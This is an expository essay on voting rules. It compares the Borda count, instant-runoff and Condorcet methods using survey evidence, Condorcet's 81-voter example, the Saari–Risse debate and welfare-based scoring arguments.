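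The Borda count elects the highest-rated candidate only about one percentage point more often than IRV, but more often than any of the other ten scoring rules that Green-Armytage and colleagues tried. The success rate rises from 90.3% when a second place counts for nothing to 95.1% when it counts for 0.4 of a first place. It peaks at 95.4% with Borda's 0.5, then falls to 95.0% at 0.6 and 87.7% at 1.

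This result would be expected if German respondents placed their second choice, on average, about halfway between the other two. The evidence is indirect because, as Armstrong and Mattei found, the best points for a scoring rule can differ from average utilities when voters' preferences are related. Like Merrill's results, it concerns only winners, not Borda losers.

Green-Armytage and colleagues favour Condorcet-Hare, which is almost as likely as Borda to elect the highest-rated candidate and much harder to manipulate. IRV's 98.04% is another reason to think that the rankings on IRV ballots are mostly honest.

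The American surveys gave similar results. But in both countries, the three politicians in a synthetic election may never have run against each other, and respondents were not choosing among them.

### Voters who both ranked and rated

An exit poll in the Austrian state of Styria comes closer to a real election. Darmann and Klamler (2023), in *Does the rule matter?*, surveyed 937 people outside nine polling stations in Graz during the 2019 state election. Voters ranked the six parties, marked the ones they approved of, and rated each from −20 to +20. Supporters of the right-wing FPÖ were much less willing to take part than others, so Darmann and Klamler gave each of them a weight of 2.48 and adjusted for the other parties in the same way.

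| Party | Share of Borda points | Borda place | Average rating | Rating place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 21.98% | 1 | 8.35 | 1 |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | 18.57% | 2 | 2.91 | 5 |
| SPÖ (social democrats) | 18.08% | 3 | 3.00 | 4 |
| NEOS (liberals) | 17.77% | 4 | 5.89 | 2 |
| KPÖ (communists) | 16.31% | 5 | 4.69 | 3 |
| FPÖ (right-wing) | 7.28% | 6 | −9.61 | 6 |

The Borda count and the ratings agree on the best and worst parties. The worst, the FPÖ, was easy to identify because 67% of voters ranked it last, which also makes it the Condorcet loser. The two methods order the parties in between quite differently. The ÖVP is just ahead of NEOS in Borda points but three places behind it in the ratings.

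The likely reason is that rankings don't show how much voters disliked the ÖVP. Only 2.2% ranked it last, the lowest share for any party, because people who disliked both the ÖVP and the FPÖ usually put the FPÖ last. For example, a left-wing voter might rank NEOS fourth, the ÖVP fifth and the FPÖ sixth, and rate them 5, −15 and −20. The Borda count treats the two gaps as equal, although the gap between NEOS and the ÖVP is four times as large as the gap between the ÖVP and the FPÖ.

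The same place in a ranking can also reflect different ratings for different parties. Of the voters who ranked the FPÖ last, 74% gave it the lowest possible rating, while 27% of those who ranked NEOS last gave NEOS that rating. The best results for the Borda count assume that a given place is worth the same whichever candidate occupies it, and these ratings are evidence against that assumption.

The Greens would also have won under IRV. But NEOS, which had the second-highest average rating, would have been eliminated first because it had the fewest first choices, and the FPÖ would have outlasted the KPÖ. The order in which IRV eliminates candidates is therefore a poor guide to how much voters like them, even when the winner is the same.

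Some of the disagreement between rankings and ratings may come from mistakes. Only 63% of voters gave rankings and ratings that were fully consistent. The others rated at least one party above another that they had ranked higher. Voters also used the long scale coarsely, and more than 82% of the ratings were multiples of five, including zero.

Other surveys differ on how much the choice of rule matters. *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules* (Darmann, Grundner and Klamler, 2019) finds that rules based on rankings and ratings largely agree when applied to real preferences. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election, in which participants gave their opinions of the candidates and voted under several rules, including IRV. Bernie Sanders was the best candidate by both utilitarian and Condorcet standards,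 but IRV and plurality elected Hillary Clinton. Sanders was not on the ballot that November, and a general election campaign might have changed opinions of him.

### How the scale changes the ratings

Ratings are a less direct measure of utility than they seem, because they depend on the scale used. The best evidence comes from an experiment during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, described in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014). After casting their official votes at five polling stations, 2,340 people filled in two experimental ballots, one for approval voting and one for "evaluative voting", in which voters grade every candidate and the highest total wins. The grades were 0, 1 and 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1, 0 and 1 in Louvigny, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

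In the experiment, the official two-round system favoured "exclusive" candidates, who aroused strong feelings for or against them, while approval and evaluative voting, which let voters support several candidates, favoured "inclusive" candidates, whom many people liked at least moderately. Nobody ranked the candidates, so the experiment cannot show whether Borda scores match the grades.

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, then compared the scales, weighting the ballots so that each town's official votes matched the national result. These are the places of six of the ten candidates:

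| Candidate | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| François Bayrou | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Marine Le Pen | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Eva Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Voters graded differently on the −1, 0, 1 scale than on the 0, 1, 2 scale, although subtracting 1 from every grade converts the second scale to the first without changing the order of the totals. After adjusting for the different labels, the average grade was 46% higher on the scale with a negative number. Le Pen's and Sarkozy's averages hardly changed, while those of most other candidates rose, so Le Pen fell from fifth place to eighth.

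Part of the explanation is that a blank counted as 0, which is the lowest grade on one scale but the middle grade on the −1, 0, 1 scale. The −1, 0, 1 scale therefore helped little-known candidates whom many voters left blank. But several candidates also received the top grade much more often on that scale, which blanks cannot explain. Most voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved of, apparently because 1 was the only positive number. They also seemed reluctant to give a negative grade to candidates they did not firmly reject.

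Each town used a different scale, so this comparison relies on the weights to remove other differences between the towns' voters. The length of the scale seemed to matter less than the labels. Baujard and colleagues found no clear difference between the 0, 1, 2 scale and the 0 to 20 scale after grouping the latter's 21 grades into three.

The order of voters' preferences was more stable than their grades. Voters graded a candidate they approved of below one they did not on only 3% to 4% of the ballots with three grades and 9% of those with 21. This test is easier to pass than the one that 37% of Styrian voters failed, but the results suggest that changing the labels altered the grades far more than the preferences. This stability is an advantage of rankings, and so of the Borda count, even though rankings contain less information than grades.

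Voters can also rate candidates strategically. If the highest total rating decides an election, a voter whose honest ratings of three candidates would be 100, 80 and 0 might give the second candidate 0 to help the first. In the German data, some group of voters could have gained from insincere ratings in 82% of elections under this rule. Survey respondents have no such incentive, and Darmann and Klamler deliberately did not mention voting rules to theirs. But the French researchers asked people to treat the experimental ballots as a real vote, so some of the grades may reflect tactics as well as opinions.

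### Putting voters on a common scale

Some people use the whole rating scale, while others stay near the middle. If one voter rates A 60 and B 40, and another rates A 0 and B 100, B has the higher total, 140 to 60. Rescaling each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1 makes A and B tie.

The first voter may care less about the result, or may care just as much but avoid extreme numbers. Adding up the original ratings assumes that the whole difference reflects a real difference in benefit, while rescaling assumes that none of it does. We can't tell from the ratings alone which assumption is closer to the truth. Even if we could, it would still be a moral question whether people with more at stake should have more influence over what counts as the best result.

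Random differences in how voters use the rating scale average out in a large electorate, as differing stakes do in Pivato's model. But they do not average out if one party's supporters tend to use extreme ratings and another's tend to avoid them.

In the German elections, this choice sometimes changes which candidate has the highest total. The candidate with the highest rescaled total also had the highest original total in 95.50% of the elections, barely more than the 95.42% for the Borda winner. So once every voter has the same range, knowing exactly where each voter rated the middle candidate hardly helps to identify the candidate with the highest original total. This suggests that most of the Borda count's errors by that standard come from ignoring how much of the scale each voter used, and few from assuming equal steps. Someone who thinks every voter should have the same range would not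 count all of these as errors.

Rescaling also makes ratings depend on who else is running. For the voter who rates A 60 and B 40, the rescaled gap between them is 1 if they are the only candidates. If C enters and the voter rates C 0, the rescaled ratings become 1 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C. The gap between A and B shrinks to 1/3, although the voter's opinion of them has not changed.

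## The dispute over majorities, ranks and utilities

People disagree about what an election is for, so even complete and honest ratings would not settle who should win. Some think an election should respect majorities, so that a candidate whom most voters prefer to each rival always wins. Others want to reward candidates who rank high on many ballots, or to produce the most total benefit. The same candidate often meets all three standards, but in an example that Condorcet published in 1785, different candidates meet the first two.

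### Condorcet's 81 voters

| Number of voters | 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | C | A | B | A |

A beats B 41 to 40 and C 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. Plurality voting also elects B, with 39 first-place votes to A's 31. Under IRV, C drops out and A wins the final round 41 to 40.

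A different scoring rule could elect A only by giving more points for second place than for first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If a second place is worth s times as much as a first place, A scores 31 + 39s and B scores 39 + 31s, so B leads whenever s is less than 1. Peter Fishburn generalised the example in 1974, showing that for any number of candidates m, there is an election in which every scoring rule puts at least m−2 candidates above the Condorcet winner.

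In *The French Connection*, Barnett translates what Condorcet wrote about Borda's method. Condorcet never named Borda, calling him only "a celebrated Geometer". He granted that the method was simple and could avoid many of the faults of plurality voting, but said it was not entirely safe from them.

Condorcet also objected that irrelevant comparisons decide the result. B loses to A by one vote but gets nine more votes against C than A does, which gives B its eight-point lead. Condorcet saw no reason to consult votes about C when deciding whether A or B is better.

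Those nine votes come from ballots with C in the middle, since ten voters rank B, C, A and only one ranks A, C, B. Borda would say that these voters see a bigger difference between A and B than the others do. According to Barnett, Borda used equal steps because nothing suggests that a voter sees a bigger gap between first and second than between second and third.

Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, a post on an economics blog, argues more broadly that counting only first places or only head-to-head results throws away information about voters' rankings, which is rarely a good idea. But extra information helps only if it is relevant, and Condorcet denied that it was. The post also gives the Borda count too much credit for avoiding spoilers, since adding a clone of an existing candidate can change the winner.

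### Saari's case for cancelling cycles

Saari defends B without relying on how strongly voters feel. Of the 81 voters, ten rank A, B, C; ten rank B, C, A; and ten rank C, A, B. Saari considers this group a tie because each candidate is first on ten ballots, second on ten and third on ten. Three more voters, who rank A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, balance in the same way. Removing these 33 voters leaves 28 who rank B, A, C and 20 who rank A, B, C, so B wins.

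The cycles account for A's majority over B. A beats B by 20 to 10 in the group of 30 and loses by 2 to 1 in the group of three, for a net lead of nine votes. B leads by eight votes among everyone else, so A wins by one.

Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, extends this to every three-candidate election. He argues that two voters with opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, should also cancel out. Every scoring rule treats a balanced cycle as a tie, but only the Borda count also treats a pair of opposite rankings as a tie. Head-to-head majorities cancel opposite rankings but not cycles. Saari concludes that the head-to-head count is at fault whenever the Borda and Condorcet winners differ.

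Saari's explanation is that head-to-head totals do not show whether each voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The totals would be the same if one voter ranked them A, B, C, another C, B, A, and a third preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Five combinations of three voters produce these totals, and four of them include at least one voter with circular preferences like these. Saari therefore argues that majority voting makes allowance for irrational voters who do not exist.

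A more practical version of the argument supposes that the 33 voters live in one district and the other 48 in another. In the first district, each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other by 21 to 12, so any rule that treats the candidates alike must declare a three-way tie. B wins the second district. Yet if the districts vote together, A is the Condorcet winner. The encyclopedia calls this failure of consistency the multiple districts paradox. The Borda count satisfies consistency, but no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can.

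### Risse's reply

The philosopher Mathias Risse defended majority rule against Saari in a working paper, *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003), and gave his fullest answer in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). He accepts that opposite rankings cancel out, but not that cycles do. Removing one voter with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB takes away two votes for A over B but only one for B over A, so someone who cares about head-to-head preferences has no reason to consider the removal neutral.

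Risse's own version of majority rule selects the best-supported ranking of all the candidates. A ranking gets one point each time a voter agrees with it about a pair of candidates. For Condorcet's 81 voters, the ranking A, B, C gets 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 points and B, A, C gets 169. Without the 33 voters whom Saari cancels, the ranking B, A, C leads by 124 to 116. So Saari can treat those voters as irrelevant only by assuming that support for a ranking is not what matters.

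Risse also rejects the argument about circular preferences. He says the Borda count requires rankings, so its defenders can hardly object to how majority rule would treat voters who have none. Saari answers in a note to *Which is better* (2006) that the Borda count can handle these voters by adding up their head-to-head votes. A voter with circular preferences about three candidates then gives each of them one point. That is correct, but it does not explain why the possibility of such voters should matter when everyone has submitted a ranking.

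Risse thinks that Condorcet methods and the Borda count are both reasonable, and that neither side can refute the other without relying on its own view of what voting is for. Saari complains that "reasonable" has little substance here. But Risse does have a test for objections. A strange result counts against a method only if its defenders cannot justify it on their own terms, or if their arguments for the method fail. By that test, the district paradox is a real problem for Condorcet methods, since most majoritarians would find it odd too. Clones are a similar problem for the Borda count, especially for someone who defends it as a measure of strength of preference.

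### Voting as a search for the right answer

Condorcet's jury theorem is another argument for majorities, which applies when one candidate really is better and voters are trying to work out which. If each voter is independently more likely than not to choose the better of two candidates, the majority in a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right.

With more candidates, the theorem supports both sides. Risse notes that the ranking with the most head-to-head agreement is also the most likely to be correct. But if voters are only slightly better than chance at judging each pair, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best.

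In the example with 81 voters, a small change in the voters' accuracy changes whether A or B is more likely to be the best candidate. If all six orders of merit are equally likely beforehand and voters judge every pair equally well, the most likely order is A, B, C. But if voters are right about each pair 51% of the time, B is more likely than A to be the best, because the orders with B first are together more likely than those with A first. At 52%, A is more likely.

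Under this argument, votes about C are useful because they are indirect evidence about A and B. Condorcet's objection does not account for this. The argument suits a jury or a panel of experts better than an election in which people want different things.

### A different majority argument for IRV

IRV does not always elect the Condorcet winner, but its supporters can appeal to majorities too. Foley and Maskin give an example in which 45% of voters rank Red > Purple > Blue, 25% rank Purple > Red > Blue, and 30% rank Blue > Purple > Red. IRV eliminates Purple, and Red then beats Blue by 70% to 30%. Yet 55% of voters prefer Purple to Red and 70% prefer Purple to Blue, so Purple is the Condorcet winner. Purple is also the Borda winner. In Foley and Maskin's view, electing Red violates the principle that the will of the majority should prevail.

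Hyman and co-authors (2024), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, defend a different idea of a majority. A Condorcet method counts every ballot in each head-to-head contest, but they interpret IRV as leaving out the ballots of voters who prefer another major candidate to both contestants. Blue's supporters therefore have no say between Red and Purple, and Red wins that contest by 45 to 25. Everyone has a say between Red and Blue, because Purple is not a major candidate.

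Someone might think Red deserves to win because Red has a large base of committed supporters, while Purple relies on voters who would rather have somebody else. The weakness of this argument is that IRV's own order of elimination determines who counts as a major candidate. Someone who thinks IRV was wrong to eliminate Purple will not accept that order as a reason to ignore 30% of voters when comparing Purple with Red.

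### Comparing the costs

Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy* tries to compare the loss from overriding a majority with the loss from ignoring strength of preference. If the Borda count overrides a majority, the loss is the majority's lead as a share of its votes. If majority rule overrides the Borda order, the loss is the gap in Borda points as a share of the higher score. In Condorcet's example, the loss is 1/41, or 2.4%, if B is chosen over A and 8/109, or 7.3%, if A is chosen over B, so B is the better choice by this measure.

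On average, however, Nitzan and Nitzan find that majority rule has a lower cost than the Borda count. They also find that plurality voting has a lower cost than majority rule when strength of preference is measured by first places instead of Borda points. The results therefore depend heavily on how strength of preference is measured. The percentages also may not be comparable, since 69 of B's 109 points come from the contest with C, while the other cost is calculated without C.

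### Why Maskin recommends Condorcet voting

Maskin characterised the Borda count with a theorem about strength of preference, but in March 2025 he and Foley recommended Condorcet voting for political elections. They acknowledge that the Borda count always produces a winner, apart from ties, and takes account of how strongly voters feel. But they prefer Condorcet voting because Borda voters can gain by ranking a strong rival insincerely low. They argue that a carefully chosen rule for breaking cycles can make Condorcet voting resistant to such tactics.

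Kiribati's legislature has used a version of the Borda count to choose the candidates for president, who then face a popular vote. According to the political scientist Ben Reilly, members voted strategically in 1991: they gave their lower rankings to dummy candidates instead of serious rivals, which kept two of the most popular contenders off the final ballot.

Foley and Maskin also think that the main drawback of Condorcet voting, that a cycle leaves no winner, hardly ever matters. They cite 155 elections in New South Wales between 2015 and 2023 in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. All but one of these elections had a Condorcet winner.

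A theorem by the economist Duncan Black helps explain this. Suppose preferences are single-peaked, and let x be the favourite of the median voter on the left-to-right spectrum. Any rival to the right of x loses to x, because everyone whose favourite is x or further left prefers x, and they are more than half of the electorate. The same argument applies to rivals on the left, so there is always a Condorcet winner.

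Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, but the Borda and Condorcet winners can still differ. In Maskin's own example, 55% of voters rank y, x, z and 45% rank x, z, y. These preferences are single-peaked if the candidates are ordered y, x, z from left to right. The Condorcet winner is y, the median voter's favourite, but the Borda winner is x, the candidate in the middle. Recommending Condorcet voting means accepting y as the winner, despite the evidence that x's supporters feel more strongly.

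This is consistent, because Maskin's theorem is about how to interpret sincere rankings, while a voting rule also affects how people vote. But Foley and Maskin treat majority will as a democratic principle in its own right, as well as a safeguard against tactical voting. They also admit that nobody knows how serious strategic voting would be in practice, so their recommendation depends heavily on that principle.

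### Should strength of preference count?

Total benefit is an obvious goal if one can compare benefits between people. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons have no scientific basis, because no observation shows whose preference is stronger. A common reply is that people make them all the time. A health service that spends money on an operation for one patient instead of a minor treatment for another assumes that the first patient will benefit more. Such choices make comparisons meaningful in clear cases, but they do not provide a scale for adding up the preferences of thousands of voters.

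Another objection is that voters would exaggerate if an election depended on how strongly they claimed to feel. That is a serious problem for a voting rule, but it matters less for a yardstick, because simulations and surveys do not decide who wins.

The moral objection is that each person's vote should count the same in an election among equals. It applies even if everyone is honest and researchers can measure benefits perfectly. The political scientist Iain McLean argued that if a majority winner exists but another candidate wins, the votes of that candidate's supporters have counted for more. Thomas Schwartz added that favouring people with intense preferences means favouring the bigoted, greedy and meddlesome.

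The philosopher Michael Dummett thought majority rule gives too much importance to the number of satisfied voters. He considered it more reasonable to maximize voters' total satisfaction. On this view, a majority vote is only a rough way of finding the option that does so. In a passage that Risse quotes, Dummett describes the Borda count as another "rough means of weighting preferences", which becomes less crude as the number of options grows. This last claim is hard to reconcile with clones, which add options without adding information.

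The Borda count gives every voter the same points to assign, so a fanatic has no more influence than anyone else. But for the same reason, it cannot reflect that an election matters far more to one group than to another.

The Borda count limits what a majority can do. Suppose a share q of voters rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. With m candidates, A beats B only if q is more than (m−1)/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and three quarters with four. If 51 of 100 voters rank A, B, C, D and the other 49 rank B, C, D, A, then B wins by 249 points to 153. This protects the 49 even if they hardly care who wins and the 51 consider any winner but A a disaster.

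### Why add the benefits up?

Suppose we could measure exactly how much each voter would benefit from each candidate. One argument for electing the candidate with the highest total benefit is that people who did not know which voter they would be might want the highest average. But they might also worry about being one of the losers, because a total ignores how the benefits are distributed, and a large gain for some voters can outweigh a ruinous loss for others.

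Armstrong and Mattei show that the points each place on a ballot should get depend on how welfare is measured. Under certain assumptions, the best points for maximizing total utility are the average utilities at each place. Under the same assumptions, the best points for maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, are the average logarithms of the utilities in a large electorate, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

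For three candidates with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average logarithms are −1/3 for first place, −5/6 for second and −11/6 for third. If first place is worth 1 and last place 0, second place should therefore be worth 2/3, compared with 1/2 in a Borda count. The product is more sensitive to very low utilities, so avoiding last places matters more.

Armstrong and Mattei also consider giving more and more weight to the voters who benefit least. The best points then approach those of a rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places, provided that utilities cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. If the weight goes instead to those who benefit most, the best points approach plurality's.

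| Aim | Value of second place | A and B with Condorcet's 81 voters | Lowest in the 19-voter election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1/2 | 50.5 and 54.5 | A |
| Highest product | 2/3 | 57 and 59.7 | A |
| Best result for the worst-off voter | Approaches 1 | 70 and 70 | A |
| Best result for the best-off voter | Approaches 0 | 31 and 39 | C |

None of these aims favours A in Condorcet's example, though A ties when only the worst-off voter counts. In other elections the choice of aim changes the winner. If 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank C, B, A, the Borda count elects A by 102 points to B's 100. If first place is instead worth 1 point and second place 2/3, B beats A by 66.7 to 51. So anyone who uses Borda scores as a guide to welfare has already chosen total utility over the product of utilities.

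The product's clear advantage is that nobody has to decide whose units of benefit are larger. Suppose 51 voters would get 2 units from X and 1 from Y, while 49 would get 10 from X and 20 from Y. Y has the higher total, 1,031 to 592. But X's product is four times Y's, because 51 voters get twice as much from X as from Y, while only 49 get twice as much from Y. Multiplying all of one voter's numbers by a million would not change which product is higher.

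But the product depends on what counts as zero benefit. If all the utilities in this example were 100 units higher, Y would have the higher product. Judging by the worst-off voter requires comparing people's levels of benefit, and makes the result depend on a single person. In an electorate of thousands, almost every candidate is probably very bad for somebody, so this standard would rarely distinguish between them.

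Different views of welfare can lead to the same points for each rank. Making second place worth 2/3 maximises the expected product of utilities if they are spread evenly, but the expected total if voters like most candidates and strongly dislike a few. Two people could therefore agree on how to score the ballots while disagreeing about both what voters feel and what society owes to those who lose.
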